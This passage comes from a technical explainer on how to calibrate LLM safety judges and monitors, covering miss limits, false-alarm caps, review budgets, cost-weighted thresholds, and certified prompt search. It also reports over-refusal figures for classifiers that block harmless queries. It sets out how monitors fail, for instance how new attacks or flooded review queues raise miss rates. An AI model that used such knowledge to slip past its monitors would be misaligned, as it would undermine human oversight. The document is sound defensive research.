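When the limit applies to pooled error, an operator can calculate a minimum abstention rate without choosing a method or even a score. Let μ be the judge's error rate when it decides every case, and let A be the share of cases on which it abstains. At best, every case it gives up is one it would have got wrong. Errors then make up μ − A of all cases, and the judge decides 1 − A of them, so the limit requires

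(μ − A) / (1 − A) ≤ α, which gives A ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this floor to check whether a target is realistic before any calibration. The study covers eight data sets and six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models extract names, answer questions, classify text or fill in structured records, and they release an output only if its confidence score is high enough.

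On CoNLL, a data set for finding names in text, the 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%, so it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% limit. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42% and must withhold at least 35.6%. On the question set NQ-Open, the average error rate was 80%, so any valid method must withhold at least 78% of answers. The error rate for filling in structured records was only 3%, so no outputs have to be withheld.

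Actual abstention is usually higher than the floor, and Kotte gives two reasons. Outputs can be partly wrong, and withholding a half-right answer removes only half an error. The score can also rank outputs badly, so that the model withholds good ones along with bad ones. Only bad ranking applies to a judge, because its verdict is either right or wrong.

Finite calibration data makes the targets even harder to meet. With limits of 20% or less, the best of three statistical methods found an acceptable threshold for only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, score and limit. Raising the limit to 40% helped, but the methods still succeeded for only 28% of the combinations of model, data set and score in name extraction and 13% in question answering.

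### Why the floor is tiny for misses

The same algebra works inside the unsafe class. Let m be the miss rate of a judge that decides everything. To bring the selective miss rate down to α, the judge must escalate at least (m − α)/(1 − α) of the unsafe outputs. As a share of all traffic, that is

π(m − α) / (1 − α),

where π is the proportion of outputs that are unsafe. A judge that misses half of the unsafe outputs needs to escalate at least 47% of them to meet a 5% limit. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, this is less than half a per cent of traffic. For the ordinary miss rate, whose denominator doesn't shrink when the judge escalates, the floor is π(m − α), or 0.45% of traffic.

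Neither floor can exceed π, however bad the judge is, so both are low when unsafe outputs are rare. But a judge can abstain that rarely only if every output it escalates is one it would otherwise have wrongly passed. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the judge must hold back 95 unsafe outputs to meet a 5% limit. To catch them, it escalates 3,671 outputs, of which 3,576 are safe but score like unsafe ones.

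The floor can immediately rule out a target for pooled error, as it does for high coverage on NQ-Open. It almost never rules out a target for misses, so the operator has to check how many safe outputs fall below the threshold.

### Overlap, poor ranking and few labels

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all of its correct predictions before any of its wrong ones. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the ideal ordering gives perfect accuracy until it decides 90% of cases. Beyond that point its accuracy falls, reaching 90% when it decides everything. (Solving this curve for a given error limit gives Kotte's floor again.)

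They divide the shortfall from this ideal into five parts: unavoidable ambiguity in the data, a model too simple to learn the best rule, poor ranking by the confidence score, noise from a finite sample, and a remainder for training problems and changes in the data. Their bound concerns pooled accuracy, but three of these parts (overlap between the classes, poor ranking and few labels) explain most of the abstention that a miss limit causes.

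In the running example, suppose the bell curves with means 2 apart describe the best score anyone could compute from what the judge sees. With a 5% limit on misses, the overlap between the curves alone holds back 36% of safe outputs.

Now suppose the judge's actual score is this ideal score plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The noise widens both curves, which leaves their means only 1.41 standard deviations apart, and the share held back rises to 59%. Finally, suppose the operator has only 100 unsafe calibration outputs. The operator can then let through only one of them and still be 95% confident of meeting the limit, and the typical share held back rises to 76%. Overlap accounts for 36 percentage points of that total, poor ranking for 23 and the shortage of labels for 17.

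Each part of the abstention rate needs a different remedy. More unsafe examples reduce only the last part, which accounted for most of the gap between the 42.2% of cases that Rava and Gang's method left undecided and the 19.4% that an ideal rule would have left. A better score reduces the ranking part. Overlap shrinks only if the judge receives more information.

*What Can Be Enforced?* isolates the effect of the information a judge sees, using 123 pairs of proposed agent actions. The action and instruction were identical within each pair, but one instruction came from the user and the other from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give orders. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance.

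Including the source greatly improved the ranking from a judge with 7 billion parameters, which rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. It slightly improved the ranking from a 3-billion-parameter judge, which rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. It did not help a judge with half a billion parameters, which gave equal scores in every pair.

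### Twenty-three judges and 35 violations

The main calibration test in *What Can Be Enforced?* shows how severe the label shortage can be. It used 97 ordinary user requests and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, without the surrounding conversation. All 132 items were scored by each of 23 judges, including open models, closed models and dedicated safety classifiers. The test split the items in half 500 times. Each time, it set thresholds on one half and measured errors on the other, then swapped the halves.

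With a miss limit of 5%, every judge blocked everything because each half had only 17 or 18 violations. The method sorts the n calibration violations from least to most risky and places the threshold at position (n + 1) × α, rounded down, where α is the miss limit. With 18 violations, this is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero, and position zero means blocking every output. Even a perfect judge would have blocked everything. One or two more violations in each half, for a total of 38, would have let the method set a real threshold.

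With a limit of 10%, the position is 19 × 0.10 = 1.9, which rounds down to 1. The judge then blocks everything that scores at least as risky as the least risky violation in the calibration half. Under this rule, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests (95% confidence interval 66% to 90%).

The miss rate was lower than it needed to be. If all the violations had different scores, this rule would miss about 5% of them on average. But the judges gave whole-number ratings from 0 to 100, so several violations probably tied for the lowest score. Tied outputs always fall on the same side of a threshold, and this one blocked them all.

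More labels and finer scores would have helped Gemma only to a limited extent, because the area under its ROC curve was 0.81. If its scores for safe and unsafe requests followed two bell curves that gave this area, a threshold with a miss rate of exactly 10% would still block about half of all safe requests. The small sample and the tied scores plausibly account for the rest of the 78%.

At a 20% limit, Gemma missed 13.8% of violations. The upper confidence bound on that figure was 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that the judge met the limit. The study tried four limits on each judge, which gives 92 results. The judge blocked everything in 24 of them, and the upper confidence bound on the miss rate was within the limit in only 26.

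In a smaller test on 60 hand-labelled agent actions, better judges blocked far fewer safe actions at a 10% limit on misses. A judge with an ROC area of 0.53 blocked every safe action, one with an area of 0.92 blocked 58%, and one with an area of 0.98 blocked 3%. At a 5% limit, all of them blocked everything, again because there were too few violations.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, provided more examples, with 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign ones. GPT-4o-mini, with an ROC area of 0.93, blocked 44% of the benign tasks at a 10% limit on misses, 16% at a 20% limit and 5% at a 30% limit.

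### When a little indecision is enough

Escalating a few outputs sometimes reduces errors sharply. Ndaoud and colleagues work out when this happens for two equally common classes whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread. They target a pooled error rate among decided cases, which equals the selective miss rate in this symmetric case.

Let D be the smallest distance between the means that lets a judge meet the target without escalating anything. As the target becomes stricter, the share of cases the judge has to escalate shrinks towards zero if the actual distance is between half of D and D, and grows towards 100% if it is less than half of D.

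The position of the pass threshold explains the change. A judge that decides every case puts its threshold halfway between the means, which is D/2 above the unsafe mean when the means are D apart. A judge with less separation needs its pass threshold at roughly the same height above the unsafe mean to keep unsafe outputs out. Most safe outputs still pass if the safe mean is well above that threshold, but most don't if it is below.

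If the actual distance is c × D, with c between ½ and 1, the escalated share shrinks roughly like δ^((2c − 1)²), where δ is the target error. This approximation holds only for very small targets. At everyday targets it is inaccurate and the change is more gradual, so the next table gives exact values for a 1% target, for which D is 4.65.

| Distance between the means | Error when the judge decides everything | Share escalated to reach 1% |
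|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 81% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.9% |

When the means are 4 apart, escalating one case in 26 cuts the error by more than half. If they are 2 apart, the judge has to escalate more than four cases in five to meet the same target.

A similar rule of thumb works for a limit on misses alone. The pass threshold must be 1.64 standard deviations above the unsafe mean for a 5% limit, 2.33 for a 1% limit and 3.09 for a 0.1% limit. If the safe mean is below the threshold, the judge holds back more than half of all safe outputs, so means 2 standard deviations apart are workable at 5% but not at 1%, and means 3 apart are workable at 1% but not at 0.1%.

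### Scores that rank better

An operator who can't relax the limit can look for a score that ranks fewer safe outputs among the unsafe ones. Rescaling the existing score doesn't achieve this. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, improved the confidence figures but not the ranking. The threshold therefore lets through almost the same outputs as before. Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores that use more of the model's internal features or combine different models.

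*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a monitor can gain from a better score. The monitor reads a solution to a mathematics problem as a language model writes it, scores each step and raises an alarm when a score first falls below a threshold. One set of scores came from a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge the steps of a solution. The other came from the probabilities that the solving model, Mistral-7B, gave to its own words, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. With false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong ones using the process reward model and about 50% using Mistral's probabilities.

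Schirmer and colleagues also set the threshold directly from a limit on misses. The monitor stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. The false alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose solutions were correct 90% of the time, than for Mistral, whose solutions were correct 26% of the time. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. But the false alarm rate is measured only among correct solutions, so their share doesn't directly change it. A likelier explanation is that Claude's mistakes were harder to spot or that there were fewer of them to calibrate on.

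The choice of score mattered in Kotte's study too. Self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree, performed best on seven of the eight data sets. On the question-answering sets, it had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.81, versus about 0.60 for a score based on the model's word probabilities.

Combining existing scores helped much less. Kotte trained a combined score for 34 pairings of model and data set, which raised the ROC area by an average of 0.004. The combined score never met a target that every individual score had failed to meet. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, averaging three judges gave an area of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge. Averaging cannot add information that none of the judges picked up, just as the minority veto on student feedback could not catch items that every judge had approved.

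Training a new score can raise coverage further. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* normally measures a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". It also tests a small add-on to the judge, fine-tuned to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the add-on raised coverage from 4% to 44% at a 10% limit on pooled error. But on the easier TriviaQA, at a 5% limit, coverage fell from 12% to zero.

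### Splitting the error budget between two stages

Instead of replacing the judge, an operator can send the outputs it holds back to a stronger and more expensive one. An unsafe output then reaches users if the cheap judge passes it, or if the cheap judge refers it and the strong judge passes it. The total miss rate is the sum of the two:

P(cheap judge passes | unsafe) + P(cheap judge refers and strong judge passes | unsafe).

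If the operator limits the cheap judge's miss rate to α₁ and the strong judge's to α₂, the total miss rate can't exceed α₁ + α₂. This holds even if both judges tend to make mistakes on the same outputs.

Suppose the total limit on misses is 5%, and the mean scores for safe and unsafe outputs are 2 standard deviations apart for the cheap judge and 3 for the strong one. Used alone, the cheap judge would hold back 36% of safe outputs, and the strong judge 9%.

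| Cheap judge's limit + strong judge's limit | Safe outputs referred to the strong judge | Safe outputs finally held back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% + 4% | 63% | at most 11% |
| 2.5% + 2.5% | 48% | at most 15% |
| 4% + 1% | 40% | at most 25% |

Giving the strong judge more of the budget lets more safe outputs through, but the strong judge must read more of the traffic. With the split of 1% and 4%, the system does nearly as well as the strong judge alone while running it on less than two thirds of safe outputs. The best split therefore depends on how much the strong judge costs compared with a human review.

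Calibrating the stages separately takes more labels. If each stage gets a 2.5% miss limit and half of a 5% δ, the operator needs at least 146 labeled unsafe outputs, compared with 59 for a single judge with a 5% limit.

The operator can avoid this by listing pairs of thresholds in advance, with both thresholds rising from each pair to the next. Each step can only shrink the set of outputs that pass, so the miss rate of the whole system never rises. The operator can then apply the umbrella algorithm to the position on the list as if it were a single threshold, and 59 unsafe outputs are again enough.

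### A second stage that searches the web

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tests giving an uncertain judge a second attempt with search results. The judge first decides from its own knowledge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is too uncertain, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains.

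The method searches over pairs of uncertainty thresholds instead of giving each stage a fixed share of the error budget. It chooses the pair that decides the most cases while keeping an upper confidence limit on the combined error below α. This error is pooled among the decided cases.

The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four data sets, randomly split 100 times into equal halves for calibration and testing. The table shows coverage when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, with a 20% limit on pooled error and δ at 5%.

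| Data set | Judge's own knowledge only | With web search | With web search, corrected for trying many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Other judges gained as well. Llama-3.1-8B went from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA, and the small Qwen3-4B went from 4% to 100% on PopQA.

Search helps partly by making the judge more accurate. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B judged 54% of answers correctly from its own knowledge and 79% with search results. By Kotte's formula, this improvement lowers the minimum abstention rate at a 20% limit from about a third of cases to about 1%. But before the search stage, the judge abstained on 93% of cases, nearly three times the minimum for its accuracy without search. Most of that abstention must have come from an uncertainty score that ranked its verdicts poorly, or from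 a cautious threshold.

The wording of the second-stage prompt, not just the search results, seems to account for much of the gain. Asking the judge to check its own verdict raised coverage on HotpotQA only from 5% to 7%, but running the second-stage prompt without search results raised it to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. At a 10% limit, the prompt did slightly better without the results, with coverage of 9% against 4%.

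The uncorrected web search column also overstates what the guarantee supports, because the method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the most favourable. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for trying many pairs, which removes the whole benefit of the second stage on NQ-Open. This correction is probably much too severe, because neighbouring pairs decide almost the same cases. Average test errors on these data sets stayed within the limit without it, but this does not guarantee that errors will stay within it in general.

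Stricter limits lead to much more abstention, even with search and no correction. At a 10% limit, coverage was 63% on TriviaQA and 87% on PopQA but only 2% on NQ-Open and 4% on HotpotQA. At 5%, it was 12% on TriviaQA and at or near zero on the other three.

None of these figures limits the miss rate, because a judge that approves every answer can still meet a limit on pooled error when few answers are wrong. To limit misses, an operator would have to calibrate on wrong answers alone and count how many of them either stage approves. The study doesn't report coverage under such a limit.

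## Other ways to choose the trade-off: capping false alarms, fixing a review budget or weighing costs

Limiting misses fixes the pass threshold, and the operator must accept the false blocks and reviews that result. An operator can instead cap false alarms or reviews and accept the resulting miss rate, or assign a weight to each kind of mistake and minimise the weighted total. These rules can all use the same judge and the same score, but they set different thresholds and respond differently when the traffic changes.

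### Capping false alarms

A false alarm is a safe output that the judge flags, whether the system then blocks it or sends it to a person. The operator caps the share of safe outputs flagged and catches as many unsafe outputs as the cap allows. This is the Neyman–Pearson problem with the classes swapped, so the order-statistic rule also works, with safe calibration outputs in place of unsafe ones.

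Safe outputs are much easier to collect than unsafe ones. If 1% of a chatbot's outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 5,900 contains about 59 unsafe ones, the minimum needed to support a 5% limit on misses. The same sample contains over 5,800 safe ones, more than enough to support a 0.1% cap on false alarms. Safe traffic also tends to change slowly, while attackers keep looking for new methods. A cap on false alarms still holds under a new kind of attack because it concerns only safe outputs.

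The operator can check the cap without labels. The false-alarm rate can't exceed the flagged share of all traffic divided by 1 − π, where π is the proportion of outputs that are unsafe. If a judge flags 0.2% of outputs and at most 1% are unsafe, its false-alarm rate is at most 0.202%. The operator can't check the miss rate this way, because misses look the same as correct passes in the logs.

Users also notice false alarms. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited how widely the company could deploy it. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Understanding AI discusses false flags on Claude Fable 5 and expects Anthropic to keep its aggressive approach while working to reduce them.

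### CRC Monitor

Schirmer and colleagues mainly use a false-alarm cap to calibrate their step-by-step monitor, CRC Monitor (short for conformal risk control). An alarm at any step flags the whole output, so only the lowest step score in each output matters. They set the threshold by applying the conformal risk control rule to safe outputs, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1. With 999 safe calibration outputs and a 1% cap, the threshold can flag at most 9 of them. The rule guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the cap on average, and a stricter version guarantees this with high probability.

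The researchers tested how well the monitor spotted wrong solutions to problems from the MATH data set and how well it spotted harmful content. For the second task, they used multi-turn conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data and single-turn exchanges from the FineHarm data set. They compared the monitor with *E-valuator* (2025), a more elaborate method that estimates how much more likely the whole history of scores is for a bad output than for a good one.

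*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate results for a 20% cap:

| Outputs monitored | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by E-valuator | CRC Monitor's average alarm point | E-valuator's average alarm point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| MATH, solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
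| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic red teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

CRC Monitor usually matched the more elaborate method, often stopped bad outputs sooner, and stayed within its cap on average. One version of E-valuator exceeded its cap on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% settings, probably because it has to estimate the likelihood ratio from limited data.

With the same 20% cap, CRC Monitor's miss rate was 0.5% on FineHarm and 68% on the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the scores. The FineHarm scores came from a model fine-tuned on that data to detect harm word by word, while the red-teaming scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

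### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, show what false-alarm rates a large service works with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions. The first cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

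The newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It adds about 1% to computing costs. Its first stage takes little compute and can flag exchanges freely, because a flag only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier.

In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the newer system. This is good evidence that the system is robust, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The testers were searching for weaknesses, so their attempts aren't a random sample of the attacks the system will face, and one vulnerability could let many unsafe outputs through.

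The average refusal rate over all harmless traffic can also be low when the rate on particular subjects is high. If 1% of harmless queries were about chemistry or biology and all the false refusals were among them, the classifiers would refuse 5% of those queries.

Anthropic has accepted more false alarms for its stronger models. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because that model was more capable in cybersecurity, but still expected fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

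### When experts read everything that passes

In their work on one-sided verification, Nie and colleagues limit how often valid mathematical solutions are rejected. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one may lose a discovery, whereas passing an invalid one only wastes the time an expert spends reading it.

In their main comparison, the researchers chose thresholds on the test data, but they also ran a stricter test on problems from the Putnam competition. They set the thresholds with the order-statistic rule, using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems and a δ of 10%. Voting scored each solution by the number of rejections in 16 judgments. In the researchers' own system, OSVerify, the same model first proposed specific errors and then checked each one 16 times.

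| Limit on rejecting valid solutions | Method | Invalid solutions rejected | Valid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 of 58 | 0 of 50 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 45 of 58 | 2 of 50 |
| 10% | Voting | 17 of 58 | 1 of 50 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 47 of 58 | 3 of 50 |

Voting rejected nothing at the 5% limit because the rule can reject at most one of the 100 calibration solutions, and at least two were tied with all 16 votes to reject. When the researchers chose thresholds on the test data, voting rejected 38% of invalid solutions at the same limit, so the gap of 45 to 0 exaggerates how much better OSVerify ranks solutions.

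Nie and colleagues also calculate how many solutions experts must read for each valid one they keep:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)),

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, r the share of invalid ones rejected and f the share of valid ones rejected. If 1% of solutions were valid, experts would read 100 per valid solution with voting at the 5% limit and about 24 with OSVerify.

### What a false-alarm cap leaves open

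A cap on false alarms doesn't limit misses. For the bell curves with means 2 standard deviations apart, a 1% cap results in a 63% miss rate. A new attack could push the miss rate to 100% without breaking the cap, so the stability that makes the cap attractive does little to reassure an operator worried about attacks.

A defender of miss limits can also reply that if an operator has too few unsafe examples to support a limit on misses, switching to a false-alarm cap leaves the miss rate just as uncertain. Schirmer and colleagues' method can cap misses instead, though at strict limits it raises many false alarms. The argument for protecting valid proofs depends on an expert reading everything that passes, whereas most safety gates release passing outputs directly to users.

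### Fixing a review budget

A company with ten reviewers can check only so many outputs a day, whatever limit it sets on misses. It can therefore fix the number of reviews and use them to catch as many unsafe outputs as possible.

If the judge can only pass or escalate, it should escalate the outputs most likely to be unsafe. If it escalated one output and passed a riskier one, swapping the two would reduce the expected number of misses without adding a review. Only the order of the scores matters, so the operator needs neither accurate probabilities nor labelled outputs to set the threshold.

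The best choice of which outputs to review is different if the judge can also block outputs. Chow's rule (1970) abstains on the cases where the most probable label has the lowest probability. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, prove that when the share of reviewed cases is fixed, the rule gives the highest possible accuracy on the rest, provided the probabilities are correct. Under the rule, an output with a 95% chance of being unsafe would be blocked without review, and one with a 40% chance would go to a person. But the rule minimises misses and false alarms combined, rather than misses alone.

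The next table shows what a pass-or-escalate judge achieves on 10,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe, when the bell curves have means 2 apart and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Reviews available | Unsafe outputs caught | Unsafe outputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 500 | 62 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 87 | 13 |

The first few reviews are very productive, which suits checks made after the model has responded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at Anthropic. After each response, Claude is given a short instruction to assess the conversation, including a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't count harmful conversations that the stronger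 classifier also missed. With a million harmless conversations a day, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false flags, so reviewers would need a way to decide which flagged conversations to read first.

A fixed budget does not limit the miss rate, so attackers can raise it by sending more attacks. If unsafe outputs rose from 1% to 5% of traffic in the example, 500 reviews would leave 241 misses instead of 38. If they reached 20%, at least 1,500 of the 2,000 unsafe outputs would be missed, even with a perfect judge.

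Someone who favors limiting misses would keep that limit and let the review budget determine how many safe outputs are blocked instead. With a 5% limit on misses, the judge in the example holds back 3,671 outputs. If people can review only 500, the operator can send reviewers the 500 with the highest safety scores and block the rest. This keeps misses within the limit but wrongly blocks about 3,100 safe outputs.

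### Putting a price on each error

The third approach compares the expected cost of passing an output with the cost of reviewing it. The judge passes the output if

P(unsafe | score) × cost of a miss < cost of a review.

If a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the judge passes only outputs with less than a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost for each output also minimises the total expected cost. If the judge can block outputs, the operator also needs to set a cost for false blocks. If a false block costs as much as five reviews, the judge would block outputs with more than an 80% chance of being unsafe and escalate those between 0.1% and 80%.

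Unlike a fixed miss limit, this rule adapts to how common unsafe outputs are. The table applies it to a judge that can only pass or escalate, with one miss counted as equal to 1,000 reviews and the means again 2 apart.

| Unsafe outputs in traffic | Pass threshold | Miss rate | Outputs reviewed | Unsafe passes per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.16 | 1.6% | 57% | 1.6 |
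| 5% | 2.98 | 0.14% | 84% | 0.7 |

When unsafe outputs are rare, a cost-based rule accepts a higher miss rate because catching each one takes more reviews. Supporters of such rules can point out that a miss limit also implies how many reviews a catch is worth, even if nobody states the number. When 1% of traffic is unsafe, one more catch would take about 360 reviews at a 5% miss limit and about 1,400 at a 1% limit. Brom and Weigang use the same comparison to choose between two rules, preferring the stricter one only if avoiding a miss is worth more than the extra reviews it takes.

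Weighing costs does not cap the miss rate, even when the judge's probabilities are accurate. If every output had a 0.09% chance of being unsafe, the judge would pass them all and miss every unsafe one. *E-valuator* illustrates the same problem for false alarms, with a judge that gives each output either a 0.5% or a 50% chance of being correct. Rejecting outputs with less than a 1% chance can reject more than 1% of the correct ones. If nine in ten outputs get the lower score, the judge rejects 8% of all correct outputs.

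### Why the probabilities need checking

Brom and Weigang prove that the cost-based threshold is optimal among rules that use only the judge's confidence, provided the judge is calibrated. For example, if a calibrated judge gives a set of outputs a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, about 0.1% of them are unsafe. To confirm with 95% confidence that the unsafe share near the threshold is no more than 0.1%, an operator would need to label 2,995 outputs from that range and find none unsafe.

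A judge can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong at probabilities near 0 or 1, where a very high cost ratio places the threshold. Brom and Weigang found this kind of failure when they studied Jev and an open-weight alternative called Laya. Both judges choose among options the user describes and return a probability for each. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers gave one option exactly 1.00. A 1.00 could mean any probability from 99.5% upwards, so an operator can't use it to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.4% one.

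Their main tests asked the models to identify what a user wanted from a short request. The system was meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy on the cases it decided without a person. Thresholds chosen from observed accuracy alone failed to meet this guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, whereas Learn then Test met it in all 190. That result applies when calibration and test data come from the same source. On new external data, even rules with a statistical safety margin, including Learn then Test, failed to meet the guarantee in two of six cases.

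Guarantees also failed when the input changed. A threshold calibrated to give 95% accuracy on English requests reached that level in only 8 of 51 other locales. Guarantees calibrated on clean text failed when the input contained ordinary typing errors, and a single typo could reverse a decision with a stated probability of 0.9999.

A promise of accuracy among accepted answers limits the equivalent of the unsafe share of passes, so it doesn't limit the miss rate even when it holds. One argument for miss limits is that setting one requires only a representative sample of unsafe outputs and scores that rank outputs reasonably well, not accurate probabilities, a known π or agreement on how heavily to weigh a catastrophe. But a miss limit also fails if the unsafe outputs change, so it avoids only some of the assumptions.

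### When each choice fits

A false-alarm cap is best when another safeguard checks what the judge passes, as when a judge screens candidate proofs for experts, or when wrongly rejecting an output does lasting harm. It also makes sense for an extra layer of defence against attacks so new that nobody has a representative sample, as long as the operator doesn't claim that the cap limits misses.

A fixed review budget suits monitoring after responses have reached users, when the aim is to find as much misuse as possible with the staff available. It is a poor choice for a gate that sends unreviewed outputs straight to users, especially if attackers can flood the review queue.

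Weighing costs works best for frequent, modest errors that a company can price from experience, such as spam or mistaken refunds. The company needs enough labelled cases to check the probabilities near the threshold and recheck them as traffic changes.

A miss limit is the better choice when one miss could do severe harm, nobody checks passed outputs, and the operator can collect unsafe examples that resemble what the judge will face. If wrongful blocks also need a firm limit, the operator can control both kinds of error by adding an undecided zone and sending the outputs that fall in it to review.

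## Certifying a judge that returns only a verdict

A judge that answers only BLOCK or ALLOW gives its operator no score to threshold. The operator can still rewrite the policy prompt and measure how often each version misses attacks. But prompts have no natural order from lenient to strict, so the umbrella algorithm, which relies on ranked scores, can't choose among them.

### Why there is often no score

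A language model picks each word from a probability distribution, so the probability it gives to ALLOW, compared with BLOCK, would make a natural safety score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the verdict as a one-bit version of this score, because a judge that gives ALLOW a 51% probability returns the same word as one that gives it 99%.

Providers increasingly withhold the probabilities that a model assigns to each word of its output. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which models return them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give up to 20 alternatives for each word, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google stopped providing the probabilities starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Even when available, they can be uninformative. *VERDI* (2026) found that when judges replied in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the probabilities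 were above 0.999.

The operator can instead ask the judge to state its confidence. Hsiao warned models about overconfidence and asked them to argue both sides before giving a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Compared with a plainer prompt, this made ten flagship models use more of the scale and reduced their calibration error on tests of factual accuracy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities when judges compared paired answers.

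The umbrella algorithm could use a stated number as a safety score, but neither study tested attacks on a safety judge.

### CPS: certifying a fixed list of prompts

Jawad and colleagues keep the one-word verdict and search for a better prompt. Among prompts with a miss rate of at most α, they want the one that passes the most safe inputs. Their first procedure, certified prompt search (CPS), has four steps:

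1. Split the labelled data at random, with 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for testing.
2. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, on each. This gives 20 candidate prompts.
3. Run the judge with each prompt on the certification attacks, count the misses and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the miss rate, with δ/20 in place of δ.
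4. Keep the prompts whose upper limit is at most α, and deploy the one that passes the most safe inputs in the certification set.

This is Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction, applied to prompts instead of thresholds, so the operator can choose freely among the certified prompts. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) had already tested a fixed list of prompts this way and returned any that met a risk limit.

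As with thresholds, testing 20 prompts takes more examples than testing one. With α and δ both at 10%, a prompt that misses no attacks must be tested on at least 51 attacks to qualify, because 0.9^51 is just below 0.10/20. For a single prompt chosen in advance, the minimum would be 22. For 1,000 prompts it would be only 88, because the minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

The next table shows how many misses a prompt can have and still qualify at a 10% limit. The attack counts come from two of the data sets Jawad and colleagues used.

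| Certification attacks | Misses allowed, one prompt | Misses allowed, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA: 903 | 78 (8.6%) | 67 (7.4%) |
| Deepset: 149 | 9 (6.0%) | 5 (3.4%) |

Jawad and colleagues made the judge's verdicts repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Operators can't do this with Claude 4.7 and later, which return an error for any temperature below 1, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation. The CPS calculation still works with random verdicts if the randomness is independent between calls, because the number of misses still follows a binomial distribution. The miss rate then averages over the judge's randomness as well as over attacks.

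### Why reusing the held-out attacks breaks the guarantee

If none of the 20 prompts qualifies, an operator might look at the held-out attacks that got through, rewrite the prompt and test it on the same attacks again. In the extreme case, the operator could copy every missed attack into the prompt as an example to block. The new prompt might then catch every held-out attack but be no better at catching new ones.

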